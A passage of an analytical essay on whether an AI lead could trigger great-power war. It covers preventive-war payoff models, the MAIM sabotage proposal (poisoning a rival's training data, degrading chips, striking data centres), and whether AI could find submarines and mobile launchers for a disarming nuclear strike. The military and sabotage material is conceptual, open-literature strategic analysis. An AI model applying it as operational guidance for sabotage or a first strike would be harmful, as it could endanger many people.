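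A's stock of weapons would also limit how much it gained from speed. Suppose A has 10,000 long-range missiles and uses two on each target. If its staff can approve 100 targets a day, the missiles last 50 days. If AI raises the rate to 500 a day, they last ten. The faster pace helps A if those ten days decide the war. Otherwise, A runs out of missiles while B's factories are still working.

The war in Ukraine is closer to a war between equals in one respect, because each side can study the other's methods and respond within months. But neither Russia nor Ukraine had the AI lead that State A is supposed to have, so the stalemate cannot show what such a lead would do. Ukraine also has no nuclear weapons, so Russia never had to fear nuclear retaliation from it.

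Feldstein told the CFR panel that the scale of targeting in Iran had shown other armed forces that AI targeting systems are useful. The number of targets was in a press release on the first day, but the cost of the war and the failure to reach a settlement took months to become clear. A government that buys similar software because of that first day may give too little weight to the nine months that followed.

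## Why the side that is behind might attack early

State B governs the island and would be content to keep it, but it might still start a war. If its generals expect State A's software and drone fleets to improve faster than their own, they will see today as B's best chance of winning. A cannot credibly promise not to use its future advantage, which is known as the commitment problem, so war is possible even if neither side misjudges anything. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2006 article by Powell as the standard example of how a shift in power can cause bargaining to fail even when states have complete information.

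### Fighting now or waiting

Suppose that holding the island is worth 1 a year to B. B values each year's benefit at 0.9 of the year before, a figure that economists call the discount factor. Holding the island for ever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9), or 10. A war would cost B one year's stake, and the winner would keep the island for good. B has an even chance of winning today, so war now is worth

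0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.0.

If B waits, it can have the whole island for one more year, which is worth 1. Next year A will be stronger and will demand as much as it can get without a fight. That leaves B with only what it could expect from a war at its new, lower chance of winning.

| | B's chance falls to 0.45 | B's chance falls to 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| War next year (chance × 10 − 1) | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| The same, valued today (× 0.9) | 3.15 | 2.25 |
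| Best peace (add 1 for this year) | 4.15 | 3.25 |
| War now | 4.0 | 4.0 |

B attacks if its chance of winning a war will fall below about 0.43, even though it has only an even chance of winning now. For example, it attacks if its chance will fall to 0.35 but prefers peace if it will fall only to 0.45.

A doesn't want this war either. It would promise B terms worth 3.4 next year instead of 2.5, which would be enough to make B wait if B believed the promise. But next year A could offer 2.5 after all, and B would accept because fighting would get it no more. B can foresee this, so it has no reason to trust the promise. A could instead give B something now that A can't take back, such as money. Since B already has the whole island, this compensation would have to come from outside the dispute and be worth at least 0.75.

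The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Suppose B's chance of winning falls by the same 15 points over three years, to 0.45, then 0.40, then 0.35. Each year, the best peace is worth slightly more to B than fighting (4.15 against 4.0, 3.7 against 3.5, and 3.25 against 3.0), so B never gains by attacking, even though it keeps getting weaker.

A high cost of war would also hold B back. If a war cost B five years' stake, fighting now would be worth nothing, and B would do better to keep the island for one more year and then give it up. With its chance of winning about to fall to 0.35, B attacks only if war costs it less than four years' stake. So if machines lower the cost of war for both sides, the weaker state may become more willing to fight, as may the stronger one.

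### Whether fear of AI would lead to an attack

An AI advantage would have to arrive quickly to put B in this position. Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, does not expect AGI before the 2030s and thinks armed forces and economies will then need more than a few years to absorb it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to reach some fields long before others. If he is right, B will face something more like the three-year decline than the sudden one. A jump in cyber weapons, or research that suddenly ran ten times faster, would be more dangerous.

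B also has to guess what A's research will produce. Suppose B's chance of winning would fall to 0.35 after a breakthrough and stay at 0.50 without one. B is then better off attacking only if it thinks a breakthrough is more than about 44 per cent likely. Patell and Guest list three things that an American rival might doubt: that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage at all, that the United States is about to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. A modest change in these beliefs could determine whether B attacks. If B gives each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance of all three is 34 per cent and B waits. At 80 per cent each, the chance of all three is 51 per cent and B attacks.

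In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared that a rival would gain a decisive advantage, but they see several reasons to doubt that this would happen over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power, since the United States and China lead in AI. Citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, they find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Patell and Guest place Burdette and his co-authors at the sceptical end of the debate about how likely preventive conflict is.

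The nuclear objection is the strongest of these because it does not depend on what leaders think of AI. Leaders' skepticism about AI gives less protection against an early attack. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he does not regard the subject as science fiction.

Rendall and colleagues conclude that a preventive war is doubtful but possible. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and a government might do so again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's best systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. In the example, that evidence could raise B's estimate of the chance of a breakthrough from well below 44 per cent to well above it within weeks.

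Taiwan makes the problem worse because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into a war. Territory with chip factories is also unusually hard to bargain over. If the island in the example had the factories, B could not settle the dispute by giving A part of the island without making A stronger in the next dispute.

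Leaders have considered preventive attacks more often than they have carried them out. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. These cases show that fear of a rising rival can lead people to consider an attack, and that governments can live with shifts in power they had called intolerable.

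The state that is behind may not want to stop the leader. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, steal or copy what it can, and then put the technology to better use. Attacking American laboratories would spoil that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan (2025) goes further in dismissing the danger and gives Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's idea of a preventive strike as an example of hype about military AI.

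### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of falling behind could keep the peace. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain dominance through AI, which would deter states from trying. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which each superpower could destroy the other. They consider a rival's project a threat whether it succeeds or fails, because the rival might use a superintelligence against other states or lose control of it.

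The plan proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues includes a series of increasingly serious measures. Spies would first learn what the rival was building. Insiders or hackers could then secretly corrupt the training data, make chips fail more often or leave the finished model with disappointing abilities. If that did not work, a state could openly attack the cooling systems or power stations that keep a data centre running. The next step would be missile strikes on the data centres themselves, though the researchers think these would probably be unnecessary. The last would be threats against targets unrelated to AI.

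Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the leader could not protect itself. No existing defence would protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site during construction. They conclude that the United States and China are already in this position, whether or not they have noticed. They recommend reducing the danger by agreeing on what each step of the escalation ladder means, placing large data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer chatbots.

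Sabotage would let B avoid a war if it were reliable. In the example where B's chance is about to fall to 0.35, suppose B loses 0.2 from sabotage, including from A's likely retaliation, and successful sabotage keeps B's chance at 0.50 for another year. B then prefers sabotage to war only if it is more than about 70 per cent likely to work. At 60 per cent, sabotage is worth 3.86 to B, less than the 4.0 that B expects from fighting.

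Sabotage might not be so dependable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare it to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear programme back but did not end it, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. Hendrycks and colleagues also see an advantage in AI training being unpredictable, because A might blame a failed run on bad luck. But the same unpredictability would make it hard for B to tell whether its attack had worked. And if A never realised that B had attacked, the attack could delay A's project but would not deter A from starting another.

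Mazarr and two RAND colleagues object that the threat behind the scheme is not believable because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Their objection is most convincing against an attempt to destroy an entire AI industry. But a state might need to damage only a few sites to delay one project, and the lower steps of the escalation ladder require no missiles.

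Deciding when to act is a deeper problem. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but progress in AI has no obvious threshold, and Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's laboratories could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. B may attack a harmless project if it acts on an early warning, but if it waits for certainty, A may already be able to block the attack. A also has reason to hurry, because a superintelligence could protect it from sabotage. Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which each side studies the other's laboratories with near-paranoid intensity.

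Whether B would have enough warning depends on the pace of AI progress. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* judges that if AI advanced to superintelligence over months or years, China would probably have time to notice and respond. A breakthrough in algorithms might catch China off guard, though IAPS thinks such a breakthrough would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. But noticing fast progress is easier than knowing when a particular model justifies an attack.

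Mazarr also questions the comparison with mutual assured destruction. Peace in the Cold War depended on each side knowing that it could retaliate after any attack, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. The difference matters less for secret hacking, which states already do without going to war, than for missile strikes, which would force A to decide how to answer an attack on its own soil.

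*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to examine whether the United States and China would sabotage each other. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, yet both countries choose sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when Root includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. These results depend on the payoffs Root assigns, but they raise a problem for Hendrycks and colleagues, who need sabotage to remain mostly a threat. If each side gains from sabotage whatever the other does, restraint will not protect A's project, so A has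 less reason to hold back.

### Kreps on ambiguity and Brundage on speed

Researchers also disagree about which period would be the most dangerous. Kreps (in Kreps and colleagues) fears a long stretch before AGI in which nobody knows how far anyone else has got. When states cannot tell whether a rival is preparing to defend itself or to attack, they assume the worst and build up their own forces, which alarms the rival. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She therefore argues that a faster and more open race to AGI could be safer than a slow and secretive one.

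A simple calculation supports part of Kreps's case. If uncertainty creates a 1 per cent risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent over twenty years but 3 per cent over three. She also expects AGI itself to help, by showing leaders how the other side might see a blockade or a threat.

Brundage argues in the same volume that the danger comes from the speed of AI progress. He predicted in 2025 that, by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The superpowers had decades to work out nuclear deterrence, set up hotlines and negotiate treaties, but AI could transform the balance of power within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel that it had to strike first, even on incomplete information. Competition also encourages companies to cut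 corners. In 2023, some companies had held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks to examine a model.

Kreps and Brundage disagree partly about dates, since Kreps thinks full AGI is probably 15 to 30 years away, but they disagree more about what causes wars. More openness would help if B's main problem was not knowing how strong A was. It would not solve the commitment problem, because B could know exactly how strong A would be next year and attack for that reason. In the example, B attacks if it can see with certainty that a fast fall to 0.35 is coming, but would wait if it thought the fall was only 40 per cent likely. Preventive war therefore fits Brundage's fear of speed better than Kreps's fear of ambiguity, which fits wars that begin in miscalculation. Kreps might answer that if B knew little about A's strength, it could just as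 easily imagine a threat that did not exist.

Kreps and Brundage both want states to be able to see how much computing power their rivals use. Kreps suggests tracking chips, auditing hardware and monitoring data centres' energy use. Brundage proposes a system of inspections modelled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons. Such a system is more feasible while a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips. He warns that a state can know where the chips are without knowing who controls them or what they are used for, and that better algorithms can get more from the same hardware. Kreps concedes that a state that is open about its computing power while its rival is not may put itself at a disadvantage.

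### Making an attack less attractive

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into three strategies. Denial convinces B that an attack would fail, for example because A has hidden, hardened or duplicated its data centres. Punishment threatens B with retaliation that would outweigh any gains. Reassurance gives B a reason to prefer a future without attacking. Each strategy works on a different part of B's calculation, and the table shows how much each part would have to change to keep the peace when B's chance is about to fall to 0.35.

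| Strategy | What changes | Enough to make B wait |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | B's chance of winning if it attacks now | Falls from 0.50 to 0.42 |
| Punishment | B's cost of attacking first | Rises from 1 to 1.8 |
| Reassurance | The terms B expects next year | Rise in value from 2.5 to 3.4 |

The threat of punishment works best against open attacks. A missile strike on a data centre is plainly an attack, but A might never prove who corrupted its training data or killed one of its scientists. Even with proof, A might not dare to answer minor sabotage with a major military attack, and B would know this.

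Denial does not depend on identifying the attacker, but it could alarm B. If A buries its data centres under a mountain, B may suspect that A wants to pursue dominance without interference. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build such fortifications, just as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences, because even rumours of such defences could cause fear. In their view, keeping data centres vulnerable restrains a state that is seeking dominance. Mueller and Mazarr instead want AI industries to be hard to destroy, so that rivals are not tempted to strike.

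Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue for protection in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Under their strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons that rivals might field. The goal is to avoid disaster whichever country reaches AGI first and to keep as many options open as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller take inspiration from the developments that made the superpowers' nuclear rivalry more stable.

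This approach counters the belief that being second means defeat, and it may do more for peace when the weaker side adopts it. If decoys, spare communications and well-protected networks meant that B's chance would fall to 0.44 rather than 0.35, B would have no reason to attack early. A leading state that wanted to avoid war might therefore be wise to tolerate some of its rival's defensive preparations, although A's generals would see them as obstacles to victory.

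Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each builds resilience by gathering better intelligence on the other and investing enough to avoid falling far behind. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough.

### How a leading state could show restraint

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made doing so easy. They identify two obstacles. First, a penalty that matters to the United States today might be trivial once AI had made the country far richer and stronger. Second, intentions change, because a new president may want different things and power may change a sitting one.

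Many ordinary ways of showing good faith fail because an aggressive state could use them too. Suppose state A, which is ahead of state B in military AI, spends a fortune it can't recover on a gesture of peace. A peaceful A might do this to avoid a war, but an aggressive A would have even more reason to, since avoiding a war this year would let it dominate B later. B therefore learns little from the gesture. A public promise is somewhat better because breaking it damages A's reputation, but a dominant A might no longer care what other states think, and its voters might not punish their government for breaking a promise to an enemy.

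Patell and Guest find deposits more promising. A could place something valuable with a third party and lose it if it attacked. They suggest AI chips, which A could house in a country it does not control and still use over the internet. If A attacked B, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the deposit would have to be very large to matter to a state on the verge of dominance. A might also use its new weapons to take the chips back, although it would then have to attack the host and B at the same time.

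A could also try to make itself incapable of aggression. It might train its AI systems to refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty, or build weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. This would address the commitment problem directly, because B would no longer have to trust A's intentions. But nobody can yet make an AI system refuse reliably, and B would have to confirm that A had no secret system without the restriction. AI that was good at ordinary science could also invent weapons without these limits.

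Changes to American law and government would be easier to make. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more oversight of secret weapons programmes and requiring the president to consult it before using force. Depending on its wording, though, a consultation law might not cover a swift attack by machines. One bill, introduced in 2014, defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also backfire by leading rivals to think such weapons were close.

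Hendrycks doubts that reassurance can work. In a 2025 reply to critics, quoted by Patell and Guest, he and Adam Khoja wrote that states "cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". Patell and Guest agree that credible restraint would be very hard if a rival were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power and wanted to use it. They think a real rival would be less sure, and might also expect to catch up within a few years, so the reassurance would not have to last for ever. In the example, B attacks if it thinks each of its three fears is 80 per cent likely to be true, which makes the chance of all three 51 per cent. If A's deposits, laws and promises reduce only the third, the fear that A would use its power against B, to 65 per cent, the chance of all three falls to 42 per cent and B waits.

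## Whether nuclear weapons still make great-power war too costly

State B might not need to attack early to protect itself. As long as it could destroy several of A's cities in retaliation, A's leaders would have good reason not to attack, however well their AI performed in conventional fighting. This is a serious problem for premise 3, the belief that A would suffer little harm in a war.

### War as an auction

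Fearon makes the case in full in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he argues that nuclear weapons matter mainly because a state can use them to devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. He thinks people who look only at the size of the explosion misunderstand the weapons.

North Korea is Fearon's main example. Its population is 7 per cent of the United States' and 2 per cent of China's, and its economy is tiny. Without nuclear weapons, it would be almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. With them, Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion, and the United States, despite its much larger arsenal, has not been able to make it stop building bombs. By the same reasoning, he argues that even if AI made A enormously rich, A could not use its wealth to conquer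 B.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. An intense conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war or using a few nuclear weapons, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. The side that cares more about the dispute may therefore win even if its army is weaker.

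For example, suppose a nuclear war would be a hundred times as bad for A as losing the island. A should then give up the island rather than run a risk of nuclear war above 1 per cent. If a nuclear war would be only fifty times as bad for B as losing the island, B can accept a risk of up to 2 per cent, a higher risk than A should. A's drones may win the fight on the beach, but they don't change either of these limits.

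War can still happen. Fearon names Berlin, Cuba, Kashmir and Taiwan as disputes in which states cared enough to make nuclear war a real risk. He guesses that AI will mostly favour defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. But he accepts that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. So A might take the island if B cared little about it.

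To escape the auction altogether, A would need the reliable first strike or near-perfect defence that Fearon thinks AI will not provide.

### How complete a first strike would have to be

An attack that destroys nearly all of B's weapons could still be a disaster for A. If B has 100 warheads and A has a 0.95 chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, five survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. The table shows this chance for arsenals of different sizes.

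| A's chance of destroying each warhead | B has 20 warheads | B has 100 warheads | B has 600 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | Almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 55% |

AI Frontiers concludes that China has maintained deterrence with about 600 warheads, 16 per cent of the United States' total of about 3,700.

Even with very good odds, A's expected loss is large. If A had a 0.999 chance of destroying each of 100 warheads, and each warhead that survived killed 300,000 people, the result would still be 30,000 deaths on average, about a hundred times the few hundred that A's generals forecast for the island.

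Iran's ballistic missile attacks fell by 90 per cent early in the 2026 war, which shows how far real campaigns are from such odds. If A cut B's arsenal by the same share, ten of B's 100 warheads would remain. The comparison is rough, partly because nuclear weapons would destroy a much larger area than the bombs and missiles used against Iran.

A would also struggle to work out its odds of success. To be 95 per cent confident of missing no more than one warhead in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 realistic tests in a row without a miss. It could fire missiles at a test range and practise following B's submarines, but it could not rehearse the whole attack on B's real forces. Fearon points out that success would depend on thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and people. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the former White House official Nikita Lalwani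 asks whether the president would accept without question a claim that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty.

The figures in the table also assume that each warhead's chance of surviving is independent of what happens to the others. In practice, a single cause could save many warheads at once, such as a type of decoy that fools all of A's sensors or a leak that puts B's forces on alert. If an attack destroyed all 100 warheads 95 per cent of the time and none of them the other 5 per cent, five would still survive on average, but the chance of a perfect strike would be 95 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent. If the strike failed, B could retaliate with its whole arsenal. So even if A knew the average number of survivors, it would not know its chance of escaping retaliation.

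B can change this chance by choosing where to keep its weapons. If its 100 warheads are on five submarines and A has a 95 per cent chance of sinking each one, A has a 77 per cent chance of destroying them all. B is much safer if it spreads the same warheads among many hiding places of different kinds.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Radar barely works through seawater, so navies mostly rely on sound, and the newest submarines make very little. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) notes that nuclear-powered submarines occasionally collide because they are so hard to detect. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one submarine has probably failed.

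AI might help find submarines by combining many weak signals. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, Lalwani's co-author, says software could compare sonar recordings with magnetic readings that show the disturbance from a steel hull and satellite radar images of faint wakes on the surface. He says underwater drones could then follow each submarine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that a navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom.

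The latest technical assessment finds much less promise in these methods. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only using AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, would improve detection. He expects this improvement to be gradual and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

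Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years, partly because the technology used to find them can also protect them. A country defending its submarines can install sensors, mines and underwater drones near its own coast more easily than an adversary can spread them across a distant ocean. It can also jam the adversary's sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Fearon passes on a suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

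Russia and China have more reason than the United States to worry about their submarines being found. American submarines can sail directly into tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and leave from ports close to American allies, so both countries keep them in defended waters near home. Cote (2019) likewise argues that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends on whose they are, who is hunting them and where.

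The United States has had a partial advantage of this kind before. Winter-Levy cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, who found that between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was sometimes better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realise. Its tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike. The Navy now has fewer attack submarines to hunt with. Stefanick counts 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985 and 50 in service in 2022.

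### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, and AI may be more useful against these. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training software to recognize them.

An attacker can destroy a mobile launcher without knowing exactly where it is by bombarding the surrounding area with nuclear warheads. Suppose the launcher is on a truck that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour, and the last sighting is 30 minutes old when the warheads arrive. The truck could be up to 30 kilometres from where it was seen. If each warhead destroys any truck within 3 kilometres, the attacker needs about 100 warheads to cover that area. If the sighting is only ten minutes old, it needs about 11. Faster analysis could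 therefore make an attack look feasible when it would otherwise take too many warheads.

B has simple ways to undo this gain. Doubling the speed of its trucks would quadruple the area that A has to cover. B could also hang netting over roads, hide launchers in tunnels, build decoys and move its launchers at night or under cloud. In a crisis it could shoot down satellites to create gaps in A's coverage, though this would be very provocative. Winter-Levy and Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that many of these measures require little technology, so B would not need AI as good as A's.

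Bracken (2026), in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, is much more confident that mobile nuclear forces can be found. He writes that AI, together with space sensors, drones and hacked phones, can now track and destroy moving targets, including submarines and many missiles. He compares this to an insurance company's phone app, which records a customer's speed, acceleration and turns and can tell whether a parent or a teenager is driving. The app shows how much software can learn from good data, but customers supply that data willingly to get a discount, whereas a missile launcher's crew has good reason to leave its phones at the base to avoid being tracked.

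Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that more data will not solve the problem. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025), a review of the book, explains one of his reasons. Some reports about an enemy's forces will be wrong, so a program needs a theory of which ones to ignore. More reports can't settle which theory is right, because they may be wrong too. According to Insight Turkey, Geist also describes "fog-of-war machines" that combine false signals, radar deception and AI-generated fakes to confuse an enemy.

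B also knows its own forces better than A does. Lin points out that B can simulate attacks on its own launchers and test which countermeasures work, while A has to plan without knowing what B will do. Past forecasts of perfect surveillance have also been wrong. In 1996 the chief of staff of the US Air Force predicted that in the first quarter of the 21st century militaries would be able to find and target anything that moved on the Earth's surface, but in 2026 Iran was still firing missiles from hiding places.

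### Disabling the command system

A could also try to stop B's leaders from ordering retaliation. The US network for detecting an attack and sending orders to retaliate has more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and could survive a direct nuclear hit, so finding them would not be enough to destroy them.

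The most likely way for AI to help an attacker is through a cyberattack. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, considers it unlikely that an attacker could hack warning systems outright, but thinks that AI able to find software flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos model does, could help confuse or delay them. A delay would help the attacker only if it used the time to destroy the defender's nuclear weapons, because the defender would eventually repair its communications.

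B can disconnect its nuclear networks from all others (air-gapping) and run separate networks on different software. Fearon suggests encrypted messages backed by printed tables of random codes. A LawAI commentary notes that nuclear missiles can work with 1950s technology, so B could do without some of its vulnerable modern equipment.

A would also have to keep its malicious software hidden inside B's networks, perhaps for years. If B found it, B might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. A could not test the software on the real target without risking discovery, so it would have to build a model of a network that B keeps secret.

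Even if A cut off B's leaders completely, B might still retaliate. British missile submarines carry a letter that may contain the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the country. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, a system meant to ensure retaliation if its leaders were dead, though experts disagree about how it worked. Outsiders cannot judge these defences well, because the flaws in nuclear networks and the tools for exploiting them are secret.

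### Intercepting the survivors

A's first strike can be less thorough if A also has missile defences. If A has a 0.95 chance of destroying each warhead on the ground and its defences stop 80 per cent of the rest, one warhead in 100 gets through on average. Against an arsenal of 100 warheads, A then has a 37 per cent chance of suffering no nuclear explosion, the same as if it had a 0.99 chance of destroying each warhead on the ground and no defences.

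Even a few long-range missiles are hard to stop because they travel through space at about 20 times the speed of sound and can reach the United States from Russia or China in about half an hour. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was discussing spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

AI could predict a missile's path more accurately and help distinguish warheads from decoys. But A's software would need reliable data on decoys, and B could hide its missile tests or alter them to mislead the software. B could also launch from unexpected directions or use hypersonic missiles that change course in flight.

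Even if A somehow stopped every missile, B could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, and Fearon thinks worries about American missile defences contributed to the project. He also suggests that a state could smuggle small bombs into an enemy's territory, as traffickers do with drugs, and notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Hiding nuclear bombs abroad would be extremely dangerous, since the discovery of one could start a war, but a state might take that risk if it was about to lose every other means of retaliation.

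### If AI made a first strike cheaper

Some analysts think the deterrent could weaken even without a technological breakthrough. A state can protect its missiles by hiding them or putting them in hardened silos, but accurate weapons make silos less safe. In 2017 the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press found that modern missiles were much more precise than those of the Cold War and that future ones might miss by only metres. Very low-yield warheads could then destroy silos with little or no fallout. Pimpale writes that such a strike might kill tens of thousands instead of millions, which would make leaders less reluctant to order it.

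In his main argument, Pimpale says nuclear powers have been safe from a disarming strike largely because the necessary satellites, drones and interceptors would be too expensive. If country B can build a missile for $1 million and country A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, B can add missiles more cheaply than A can add defences. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military equipment to a tenth by doing much of the design, testing and paperwork. If A's interceptors cost $100,000 each and B's missiles still cost $1 million, B would lose a race to build more.

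Pimpale's own evidence suggests a smaller saving. At the two rocket companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and overheads make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. A tenfold reduction would also require much cheaper production, which Pimpale thinks is possible for some parts. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out its orientation, can cost more than $100,000, although its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

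Decoys could cancel even a tenfold saving. If each of B's missiles released one warhead and nine cheap decoys that A could not tell apart, A would need ten interceptors for every missile and would spend as much as B. Most interceptors in low orbit are also over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment, so A would have to buy many more than it could use at once.

Pimpale also expects radar satellites to detect the wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites to find submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Sanchez considered space-based sensors but did not expect them to improve detection. His peer-reviewed study is better evidence here because it examines the physical methods in detail, whereas Pimpale mainly considers what AI would make affordable. Neither study can rule out a detection method that nobody has thought of yet.

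A would probably need years to put thousands of satellites and interceptors into orbit, and B could see the deployment and add countermeasures. Lalwani concedes that very rapid AI progress could change her assessment of nuclear deterrence. B would be in most danger if A could design and build its new systems faster than B could change its hiding places.

### What a partial advantage could do

Even an imperfect first strike could help A win the auction. If A's losses in a nuclear war would be a hundred times the island's value, A would accept at most a 1 per cent risk of nuclear war to get the island. If better targeting and missile defence cut those losses by two thirds, A would accept up to 3 per cent and could outbid B, whose limit is 2 per cent. B might then give up the island even though it could still destroy some of A's cities.

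This calculation assumes that A's leaders see losing five cities as only a third as bad as losing fifteen. If they find losing even one city intolerable, a partial advantage does little to embolden them. Fearon leans towards this view. He doubts that many leaders would think a first strike worth the risks even if their chances improved, and he thinks danger is more likely to come from fear on both sides during a crisis.

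B may react long before A has a working first-strike capability. Fearon expects B to restore its deterrent but warns that its countermeasures could themselves be expensive and dangerous. Pimpale lists larger arsenals, attacks on satellites and plans to launch missiles before an incoming strike lands as possible countermeasures. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the more likely it is to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces. A's advantage could therefore raise the risk of nuclear war even if A's leaders never considered a first strike.

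States with small nuclear arsenals are the easiest to disarm. They include North Korea, which is Fearon's example of a weak country that nuclear weapons protect. If a first strike has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 20 warheads, and defences stop 80 per cent of the survivors, the attacker has an 82 per cent chance of suffering no nuclear explosion. North Korea could still bombard Seoul with conventional missiles, so South Korea might suffer badly even if the first strike succeeded. The United Kingdom has a different weakness, because it keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and so depends on a single way of hiding them.

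For a larger power such as B, the more immediate danger may be that A overestimates what it can do. If A's software estimated a 0.999 chance of destroying each of B's 100 warheads, A's cabinet would think it had a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all. If the true figure for each warhead were 0.97, the chance of destroying them all would be about 5 per cent, and three warheads would survive on average.

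## How a crisis or a limited war could escalate

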